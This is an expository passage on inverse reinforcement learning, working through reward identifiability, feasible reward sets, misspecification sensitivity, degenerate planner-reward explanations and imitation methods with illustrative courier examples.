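The learner that settled on 0 and −1 only had to find out which actions are optimal. With a noisy demonstrator, a learner has to estimate probabilities, and this makes settling harder even when there is nothing to shape. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational courier makes a single choice each day between left, with probability 0.7, and right, with probability 0.3. The ratio of the probabilities is exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for left minus the reward for right. The gap is therefore

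ln(0.7/0.3)/β = ln(7/3)/β ≈ 0.85/β.

After n days with k choices of left, the natural estimate of the gap is ln(k/(n − k))/β. Observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as Cao and colleagues note, so the estimate converges to the true gap. Its typical error is about 0.22/β after 100 days and 0.022/β after 10,000. But the estimate changes with every new choice. It can be exactly right only when n is a multiple of ten, so it is never exactly right two days in a row.

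This learner fails even learning theory's behaviourally correct standard, because its hypotheses are almost always slightly wrong. Its changes of hypothesis are also semantic, since each new gap implies different probabilities. No method could succeed for every possible gap, because there are too many real numbers for each to have a finite description.

The failure is harmless for many purposes. An inspector who reads "0.85, give or take 0.02" knows a good deal about the courier, and later revisions will mostly be small. A small error in the gap also causes only a small error in the predicted probabilities.

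The learner may even succeed exactly at a different task, which is to act as well as possible by the demonstrator's own reward, without the demonstrator's mistakes. In a finite environment where the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the learner can estimate all the action probabilities, use their logarithms as a reward and follow a best policy under it. Only finitely many policies pick a fixed action in each state, and each non-optimal one falls short by some definite amount, so the learner never chooses one once its estimation error is small enough. With probability 1, all its policies from some point on are optimal, although its reward never settles. If two actions are tied, the policy may also keep switching between them. This resembles the weak kind of behaviourally correct learning that Kummer and Ott defined for games, in which each hypothesis wins but not always in the same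 way.

The learner can again settle on one reward if the possible rewards form a finite grid. Let β = 1, and suppose the learner knows that the gap is a multiple of 0.1 between −5 and 5. Each day it outputs the grid value nearest to its estimate. If the true gap is 0.8, the estimate eventually stays between 0.75 and 0.85, and from then on the learner always outputs 0.8. This happens with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than success on every text, because a courier who prefers left could by chance go right every day forever.

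The grid has to contain the true value. The courier with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has a gap of about 0.8473. The nearest grid value is 0.8, but the gap is only 0.0027 below 0.85, the halfway point between 0.8 and 0.9. The estimate's typical error takes roughly 650,000 days to shrink to 0.0027, and until then the learner may keep switching between 0.8 and 0.9. If the gap were exactly 0.85, it would switch forever. A learner can prevent this by keeping its current value until the estimate is more than 0.06 away from it. It then always settles on the true value if the grid contains it, and on a nearby value otherwise.

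The same method works for whole reward functions. Each candidate on a finite list predicts a table of action probabilities, and any two different tables differ by at least some fixed amount. Once the observed frequencies are less than half that amount from the true table, the nearest table is the right one, and the learner outputs the first candidate on the list that predicts it. The grid ends the revisions but leaves the reward only partially identifiable. If the list contains both the original reward from the example and its shaped version, the learner will settle on whichever comes first.

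For the courier's daily choice, the list of candidate gaps can even be infinite, such as a list of every fraction. After n days, the learner outputs the first gap on the list whose predicted frequency of left turns is within √(ln n / n) of the observed one. This allowance shrinks to zero, so each wrong gap before the true one eventually fails the test for good. It shrinks slowly enough that, with probability 1, the true gap fails only finitely often. If the true gap is missing from the list, every candidate eventually fails for good, and the learner never settles on one.

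## Narrowing the set of possible rewards

A learner that watches one demonstrator in one environment can settle on a reward, but it can't use its data to distinguish that reward from the others that fit. Watching the same goal pursued under different conditions can rule some of them out. In the earlier example, an agent at the start can enter G for a reward of 1, or visit L and come back for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a shaped reward of 4.5 for entering L and −5 for leaving it leads to the same behaviour as the original reward. With γ = 0.5, the loss of 5 is discounted to 2.5 at the start, so each visit to L earns a net 2. An agent with the shaped reward would go in and out of L for ever, while one with the original reward would still enter G.

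### Environments chosen by the learner

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner sees the complete policy in each environment. Their tasks never end, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the optimal behaviour in any environment. They treat rewards that differ only in these ways as equivalent, and ask only whether experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity.

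If the learner can choose any transition rule, it first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay put or switch to the other state, so the agent's choice shows its preference. One environment can hold all the pairs in a round, so ten rounds are enough to find the best of 1,000 states.

The learner then compares every other state with the worst and best states. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it stays when α = 0.5, the state's reward is at least halfway between the worst and the best. The learner adjusts α by binary search in all states at once. With d states, the number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error when rewards are scaled from 0 (worst) to 1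 (best).

None of these experiments can rule out the zero reward, because an indifferent agent can behave like one with any preferences. The guarantee therefore does not apply to agents whose reward is the same everywhere.

A real experimenter can close a road but can't connect any two streets at will, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a restricted list of environments. The rule always picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy learner comes within ε of that volume in n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume. They tested the idea on mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the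 reward of at least one square by more than 5.

### Several demonstrators with the same reward

Observing one noisy demonstrator in one environment determines the reward except for one unknown number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second demonstrator can reduce these unknowns to a single constant. Both demonstrators must maximise the same reward R(s, a) plus an entropy bonus of known size, but their discount factors or transition rules must differ. The observer must know these factors and rules, as well as each demonstrator's exact action probabilities.

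The behaviour of each demonstrator gives a formula for the reward in which only the values of the states are unknown. The two demonstrators share the same reward, so their formulas must agree, which gives linear equations for the two sets of values. The reward is fixed up to a constant if the equations leave no other freedom.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test. With S states, the matrix of the system must have rank 2S − 1, meaning that 2S − 1 of its equations are independent. If only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. For each state, one subtracts the next-state probabilities of one action from those of another, and the matrix formed by the resulting rows must have rank S − 1.

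The example with G and L fails this test. At the start, the two actions lead to G and L, which gives one row with 1 for G and −1 for L. The agent has no choice in L or after G, so the other rows contain only zeros. The rank is therefore 1, but the test requires a rank of 2 when there are three states.

To see what remains open, let g be the reward for entering G, e for entering L and l for leaving L. Compared with entering G at once, visiting L first loses

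g − (e + γl + γ²g).

The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β reveal this loss directly. An agent that maximises entropy gives an equivalent equation after a correction for the entropy bonus. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, three agents with different discount factors give these equations:

| Discount factor | Observed loss | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19g − e − 0.9l = 0.19 |
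| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75g − e − 0.5l = 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99g − e − 0.1l = 0.99 |

The first two equations give e = 1.45(g − 1) and l = 1.4(1 − g) but leave g free. They rule out the shaped reward of 4.5 and −5, but they allow g = 2, e = 1.45 and l = −1.4, under which the agent again seems to value L. Substituting these formulas into the third equation gives 1.31 − 0.32g = 0.99, so g = 1 and the other two rewards are 0. If L also had a door straight to G, the matrix would gain a second independent row, and two agents would be enough.

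Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a courier may enjoy sunshine but can't control the weather, so this preference never affects the courier's choices.

Such a gap may be harmless if the aim is to act well in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the known demonstrators gives an optimal policy there exactly when watching another demonstrator in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. They also express this as a rank condition. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward, but it was enough to compute optimal policies for other wind patterns.

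Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, data from two demonstrators gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same kind of data identified it exactly, but the data can't confirm this assumption.

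### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

These results require someone to arrange informative environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that must take tasks as they come. The person it works for has a fixed reward for each state, which the learner doesn't know, such as a dislike of blocking other vehicles. Each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking. The learner proposes a policy, and the person checks it. If the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. Otherwise the learner receives no demonstration.

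For example, suppose the only unknown is the reward for crossing a toll bridge, which is between −1 and 1. Avoiding the bridge has a reward of 0, and ε = 0.1. The learner starts with the midpoint, 0, but the true reward is −0.7.

1. The first task offers a bonus of 0.5 for crossing. The learner expects a total of 0.5 and crosses, but the true total is −0.2. The person demonstrates avoiding the bridge, so the learner keeps only the range from −1 to 0 and moves its estimate to −0.5.
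2. The next task offers 0.55. The learner expects 0.05 and crosses, but the true total is −0.15. The range shrinks to −1 to −0.5, and the estimate moves to −0.75.

From then on, the learner can choose wrongly only when the bonus is between 0.7 and 0.75, and it then loses at most 0.05. A loss that small does not count as a mistake, so no future task will move the estimate from −0.75.

With d unknown rewards, an ellipsoid replaces the range, and its centre is the estimate. The learner's policy was best under the estimate, but the person's policy was better under the true reward. The true reward must therefore lie on the side of the centre that favours the person's policy. The learner cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half it keeps. Each cut reduces the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes a reward that is within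 ε/2 of the true one in every state, so the volume can't fall below a fixed amount. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For nine unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 860 mistakes, however many tasks arrive and in whatever order.

This result answers both questions about inferred goals. The learner changes its estimate only after a mistake, and it can make only finitely many mistakes, so it eventually settles on one explicit reward. This is close to explanatory learning, but with errors of up to ε allowed. As in Gold's model, the learner usually can't tell whether it has already made its last change.

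But the reward it settles on may be far from the true one. Suppose that after the first task at the toll bridge, no task ever offers a bonus again. The learner avoids the bridge each time and never makes another mistake, but its estimate stays at −0.5. A mistake means a loss of more than 0.1, so the first task showed that the true reward is below −0.6. Any reward from −1 up to that limit is consistent with what the learner has seen. The estimate lies outside this range because the learner cuts at the midpoint, which keeps some rewards that the mistake has ruled out. The bound on mistakes still holds, but the learner never gets the tasks it would need to distinguish between the remaining rewards.

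Amin and colleagues prove that the estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state once no possible task could cause another mistake. The learner can't bring this about unless it controls the tasks, in which case it can use a much faster method. In every state, the agent can stay or move to a reference state with reward 0, and the task adds a known amount to the reward for staying. The person's choice shows whether the total is positive. A binary search in all states at once finds each reward to within 0.01 after seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

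An adversary can prevent this saving by asking about one state at a time and setting the task's reward so that the learner's decision is little better than chance. Amin and colleagues use this strategy to prove that every learner makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in some cases.

The protocol is also a lot of work for the person, who must check every proposed policy. In another version, the person sees only the learner's actions and demonstrates single trajectories, and the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each update. The bound then holds with high probability and grows roughly as d²/ε².

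### Reporting every compatible reward

When no further environments are available, a learner can report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, instead of choosing one reward. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study how much data this takes.

They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H, in which rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The learner knows the demonstrator's policy but not the environment. It can try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. Its estimate of the set is good enough if every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa. With S states and A actions, any method that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ needs, for some problem, an average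 of at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. The theorem applies if S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2, H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32. For ten states, two actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the bound is about 12,600 samples, and halving ε multiplies it by four. Trying every action equally often in every state and at every step matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Since the learner already knows the policy, all these samples go into learning the environment.

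Restricting the rewards makes the set smaller but can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the reward depends only on where the courier ends up. The first road leads to the market 50.1 per cent of the time and otherwise to the harbour, while the second leads to each half the time. A courier who takes the first road must like the market at least as much as the harbour. If the learner estimates the 50.1 per cent as 49.9, it draws the opposite conclusion. Metelli and colleagues prove that with such a restriction, arbitrarily small errors about the environment can move the set by a fixed distance.

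Large environments are another difficulty. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that learning the feasible set can require a demonstration in every state, even if the reward has only one unknown number. Suppose each of 10,000 buildings has a left and a right door, and the reward is θ for every left door and 0 for every right one. If the courier always uses the left door, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the courier uses the right door at even one building, both doors must be equally good, so θ = 0. A learner that has seen the courier use only left doors can't rule out the second case until it has seen every building.

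Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with a test. Given a proposed reward, the learner estimates how much less value the demonstrator gets under it than an optimal policy would. The reward passes if this loss is below a chosen threshold. In their example, a person offered a muffin, a cake and soup takes the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup implies a loss of 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, the loss is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, but the test can accept the first and reject the second. When the environment's transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, the number of samples the test needs depends on d and not on the number of states.

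The test shows only that a reward is consistent with the behaviour. The zero reward, for example, always passes. The loss also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the second reward by 100 reduces the loss from 1 to 0.01, although the cake is still the only optimal choice. A loss threshold therefore means little unless the proposed rewards are on a common scale.

### Choosing well without knowing the reward

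Someone who has to act may need one answer even though many rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss it could cause under any reward compatible with the data. The earlier criterion of Skalse and colleagues only tests whether the data are enough for a given use, while the worst-case loss also measures how serious any shortfall is.

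In their simulation, the task is to estimate how strongly a fictional person, Alice, prefers one way of driving to another. Six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and several comparisons, leave a set of compatible rewards that give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An answer from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value is 0.39. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback does not establish which way of driving Alice prefers.

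Lazzati and Metelli point out that if the learner has to return a reward, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose a courier's reward for using a certain street is known to be either 1 or −1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which describes a courier who is indifferent to the street. This estimate is cautious, but an inspector who read it as the courier's goal would certainly be wrong.

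### Whether a person could inspect the set

Lazzati and colleagues object that no algorithm can output an infinite set of rewards. It can't list them one by one, but in a small, known environment it can output a finite description. In the example with G and L, suppose an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 always enters G, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The feasible set then consists of all rewards that satisfy

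e + 0.9l ≤ 0.19g.

This counts as an explicit hypothesis by the standards of learning theory, because it is a finite description and an algorithm can check whether any given reward satisfies it. A learner that reads a text of all the optimal actions in a finite environment can settle on it, just as it could settle on the reward of 0 and −1. Unlike that reward, the final set doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit.

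But the inequality requires only that a detour through L be no better than entering G at once. Each of g, e and l can still take any value from −1 to 1 if the other two are chosen to satisfy it. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the agent values L. Leaving that question open is more accurate than assigning a single reward of 4.5 or −1 for entering L, but it does not specify what the agent wants.

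In a larger environment, the description is too long to read. With 10,000 junctions that each have three exits, one of them optimal, there are 20,000 inequalities. An inspector could still use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest and largest compatible reward for entering a particular street, or to check whether every compatible reward makes a given dangerous shortcut unattractive.

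When the demonstrator is noisy, the equations contain estimated probabilities, so the learner never settles on an exact set. Its estimates can still get as close to the true set as required. The inspector can rely on an answer if no further change within that margin would alter it.

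## Demonstrators who do not fit the learner's assumptions

The guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator's goal is among those the learner considers, and that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a goal into behaviour. If either assumption is false, the learner may still settle on one explicit goal, but it may be the wrong one.

Suppose a city has four districts and the learner allows for three goals: deliver only in the north, deliver in the north and east, or deliver in the north, south and west. After each delivery, the learner guesses the smallest of these goals that covers every district in the log, or keeps its previous guess if none does. This learner is confident, meaning that its guess eventually stops changing on every log, whoever the courier is.

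Suppose the courier has a fourth goal, to deliver in the north and south but never in the west. After the first southern delivery, the learner guesses "north, south and west" and keeps that guess. It is wrong about the west, but no delivery will contradict it. If the courier instead delivers in the north, east and west, the log eventually fits none of the permitted goals. The learner still settles on one of them, but it could also report that none fits.

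The fact that a learner has settled on a goal does not show that the goal is correct. For example, a learner might assign a reward of 0 to every action it has seen and −1 to every other action. If a courier who wants to save time misjudges the traffic and takes the slow road, this learner settles on a reward that favours the slow road.

### Endless revision as a warning

A learner that is explanatory but not confident may instead revise its guess forever. If the learner that always guesses exactly the sites in the log does this, the courier has no finite list of sites and so is outside the class.

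However, nobody can observe that the learner will never stop revising. It would also change its mind a thousand times for a courier with 1,001 sites. The number of changes is a usable warning only if the designer knows an upper limit on how many changes a courier inside the class can cause.

Ideally, a learner would never settle on a wrong goal. Learning theorists call such a learner reliable, but no reliable learner can learn a class that contains an infinite target from positive examples alone. If a learner can learn "any site", there is some finite log after which it keeps that guess whatever further sites appear. A courier who accepts only the sites in that log, and keeps revisiting them, will leave the learner wrongly settled on "any site". That courier's goal must be outside the class, because otherwise the learner would have learned it.

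Reliable learning is possible when the record eventually shows the courier's action after every history. A learner can go through a list of computable policies and keep the first one that agrees with the record so far. If the courier's policy is not on the list, the record eventually contradicts each entry, so the learner never settles. If the list is also finite, the learner runs out of policies on some particular day.

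But some learners keep revising for ever even when the demonstrator fits their assumptions. Behaviourally correct learners may do this, and daily estimates of a noisy courier's preference never stop changing. Contradictions are also rare when the hypotheses are rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under the Boltzmann model, some reward explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability. A learner that uses this model and allows all rewards can therefore fit a badly mistaken courier perfectly.

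### Separating the reward from the planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment, and only has to infer the reward and the planner that turns it into behaviour. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward, produces it. Every reward has a compatible planner, because one possible planner produces the known policy whatever reward it is given.

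Here are five explanations of a courier who always takes the quickest route:

| Planner | Reward | What the courier would be like |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the best route | −1 per minute | wants to save time and plans well |
| chooses the worst route | +1 per minute | wants to waste time and plans as badly as possible |
| ignores the reward | 0 for everything | wants nothing and acts from habit |
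| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for others | wants to do exactly what the courier does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for others | dislikes every action taken and takes it for that reason |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The pair that rewards the courier's own actions contains the copying reward from the ten-junction city. Watching the courier in other cities may not help, because a courier who wants to save time and plans well behaves in every city exactly as one who wants to waste time and plans as badly as possible would.

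An assistant trying to help this courier could therefore do great harm. Suppose it must choose between the hill road and the river road, and the reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. Whichever road it picks, the other could be better by as much as 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no method can lower it further. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss when nothing is known about the reward.

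Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

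This argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0, so the result applies only to languages in which the basic operations are short. The simplicity rule still fails if it counts running time as well as length, or if it limits the complexity of just the planner or just the reward.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, arguing that it has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include such differences. If the conjecture is true, a learner that follows the simplicity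 rule will choose a degenerate explanation over a reasonable one. Whether or not it is true, the learner cannot use the rule to tell a reward from its opposite.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that no evidence can change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. This is harmless if people only want predictions, but it matters for an assistant, which would speed the courier up under one explanation and slow the courier down under another.

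### Assumptions and data that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", since it applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Even the modest assumption that couriers usually do better than chance by their own standards rules out a courier who wants to waste time and always fails.

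Another approach is to learn how the demonstrator plans from tasks in which the reward is known. If an employer pays a courier only for speed on certain days, any slow routes on those days reveal planning errors, and the observer can allow for the same errors on other days. This works only if the payment is what the courier cares about on those days and the courier plans the same way on the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list several methods for inferring people's planning weaknesses and note that these methods assume the person's policy stays fixed.

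The observer could also ask the demonstrator questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a demonstrator who pays more attention to some features of a task than to others. If a courier is consistent about time but erratic about noise, the observer can learn little from the routes about how much the courier minds noise. Targeted questions about the neglected features can supply the missing information.

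Looking at how a demonstrator makes decisions would sometimes help reveal their goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same, but the algorithms behind it use different evidence, and one calls when her chances look good while the other calls when they look poor. Reading the algorithm would show which goal she has only if its variables were labelled accurately, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

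### How errors in the model affect the reward

The next question is how accurate the assumptions about the planner have to be. Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks whether the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the model of the planner. Skalse writes that "we should probably give up on IRL" if it is not.

Skalse and Abate (2022) assume that the learner converges to a reward that would produce the observed policy if the learner's model of the demonstrator were right. They consider two definitions of a harmless error. The looser one requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

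| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum-entropy demonstrator | some, but with no simple description | only a wrong noise level |

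The optimality model fails so easily because the learner treats every observed action as a best one. The Boltzmann model is far more robust to mistakes. A courier's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best exits at each junction are the ones the courier takes most often. This weak assumption about rationality is enough to find the best policies, but not to compare two routes that are both worse than the best.

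Assuming the wrong noise level for the demonstrator is harmless because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact for demonstrators who choose somewhat randomly. It also shows that if a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator in every permitted environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error.

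Skalse and Abate found that the discount factor and the transition rule, by contrast, have to be exactly right if all rewards are possible. In 2022 they presumed that nearly correct values would give a reward with similar optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this can fail badly. They measured the distance between rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, so they count an error as harmless if the resulting distance is small.

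The earlier example with G and L shows how a small error in the discount factor can matter. The demonstrator gets 1 for entering G and nothing for visiting L, and discounts by 0.89, while the learner assumes 0.9. A reward of 1 for entering G, 90 for entering L and −100 for leaving L fits the behaviour under the learner's assumption, because each visit to L is then worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With the demonstrator's actual discount factor, each visit is worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1, so an agent with this reward would go in and out of L for ever. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, and any number below 0.5, the distance between the learned and true rewards can be at least that number, whichever of the two factors is used to compare them.

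A learner's errors about the environment have a similar effect. In an example adapted from theirs, a courier on an icy grid who steps right lands on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it, with equal probability. The reward is −1 for the direct move and 2 for each diagonal one, which averages 1, so the courier often steps right. A learner that doesn't know about the ice concludes that moving directly to the right is good, but on dry ground, where the courier never slips diagonally, stepping right only earns the −1. The example also works with rarer slips if the reward for diagonal moves is larger.

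Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the preference a learner infers. With a noise level of 1, a courier who prefers left by 0.02 goes left 50.5 per cent of the time, while one who prefers right by the same amount goes left 49.5 per cent of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by one percentage point could confuse the two. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the reward's overall size does not remove the problem, since most of that size may come from parts of the reward that hardly affect behaviour.

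These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition can have a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, and the demonstrations may not show whether it does. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, examining the rewards it learns and combining it with other data. Their theorems support that advice better than they support abandoning IRL, because they don't show how often large errors occur in practice.

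### Preferences and beliefs

People can also act on false beliefs about their environment, and economists face this problem when they estimate preferences from choices. Suppose a courier can choose between a bridge route, which takes 10 minutes when the bridge is open and 30 when it is closed, and a road that always takes 15. The bridge is closed one time in ten, so that route takes 12 minutes on average, but the courier never uses it. The courier may dislike the bridge, or may believe that it is closed half the time, which would make the average 20 minutes. Publishing how often the bridge is really closed would change the courier's route if the false belief were the reason, but not if the courier disliked the bridge enough to spend three extra minutes avoiding it.

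Rawat and Rust describe the observer's task as working backwards from a policy to a reward, a discount factor and a set of beliefs about what each action leads to. By their count, in a city with ten junctions and two exits from each, the observer has to infer 211 unknown numbers from a policy that supplies only ten, even with one reward per junction fixed by convention.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the observer can estimate those beliefs from data about the environment. In the bridge example, a learner that made this assumption would mistake the courier's false belief for a dislike of the bridge. The results of Skalse and Abate apply here too, since the learner's transition rule differs from the one the courier uses to plan.

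An observer can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the directions of the serves were then enough to infer what the players believed about their chances. That reward is a reasonable assumption in tennis, but an observer who wants to discover someone's goal can't start by assuming it.

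### Demonstrators with a limit on their mistakes

A designer who can't say how demonstrators make mistakes may still be able to put an upper limit on the value lost through those mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on the value lost compared with an optimal policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each limit is a linear constraint, like those that define the feasible reward sets for optimal demonstrators.

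Suppose one courier always takes the hill road and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, while another always takes the river road and loses at most 0.1. The hill road is then at most 0.2 worse than the river road and at most 0.1 better. These two imperfect couriers show that the roads are nearly equal, whereas a single optimal courier would have shown only which road was at least as good as the other.

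Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. The set can also come close when every demonstrator is far from optimal, but then, for each seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator who is near the declared limit under some correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. A finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough.

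To test this, Kim and colleagues built a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, in which each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. They measured how much value the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward. The average loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, the loss hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who each missed most of the portals.

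They also trained a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If the hill road is 0.3 better, the courier on the river road loses 0.3, which exceeds the declared limit of 0.1, so the learner excludes the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on validation data. A constant reward satisfies any set of limits, so demonstrations can't reveal a false limit by ruling out every reward.

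## What trained networks retain of a demonstrated goal

The learners in earlier sections nearly always output a hypothesis about the goal, such as a program, a formula or a reward. A neural network trained on demonstrations may produce only behaviour. Four training methods differ in what they leave for an inspector:

| Method | How it uses demonstrations | What remains besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
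| Direct imitation | makes each demonstrated action more probable | nothing |
| Apprenticeship learning | matches the demonstrator's totals on chosen features | one weight per feature |
| Adversarial imitation | trains the policy to fool a classifier | a classifier that, ideally, can only guess |
| Joint learning | trains a reward and a policy together | a reward network |

### Matching the expert's totals

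Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced apprenticeship learning in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes on the road and tolls paid, with unknown weights. A policy's value is then the weighted sum of its expected feature totals.

Suppose an expert courier spends 30 minutes and pays 2 tolls in total. A learner with the same totals gets the same reward as the expert, whatever weights the reward gives to minutes and tolls. Both get −40 if the weights are −1 per minute and −5 per toll, and −20 if they are −1 and +5. The learner therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, without finding out whether the expert dislikes tolls.

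To match the expert's totals, the learner looks for weights under which the expert beats all the learner's earlier policies by the widest margin. It then trains a policy that is best under those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of its policies then has nearly the expert's totals. The last weights depend on the learner's earlier policies, penalising tolls if it paid too many under them and rewarding tolls if it paid too few. Abbeel and Ng therefore promised that the learner would perform close to the expert's level, but not that it would recover the expert's reward.

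### Fooling a classifier

A learner can match the expert's total for every listed feature and still behave differently in ways those features don't record. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the list with a classifier, a network that learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. The learner earns reward for steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's.

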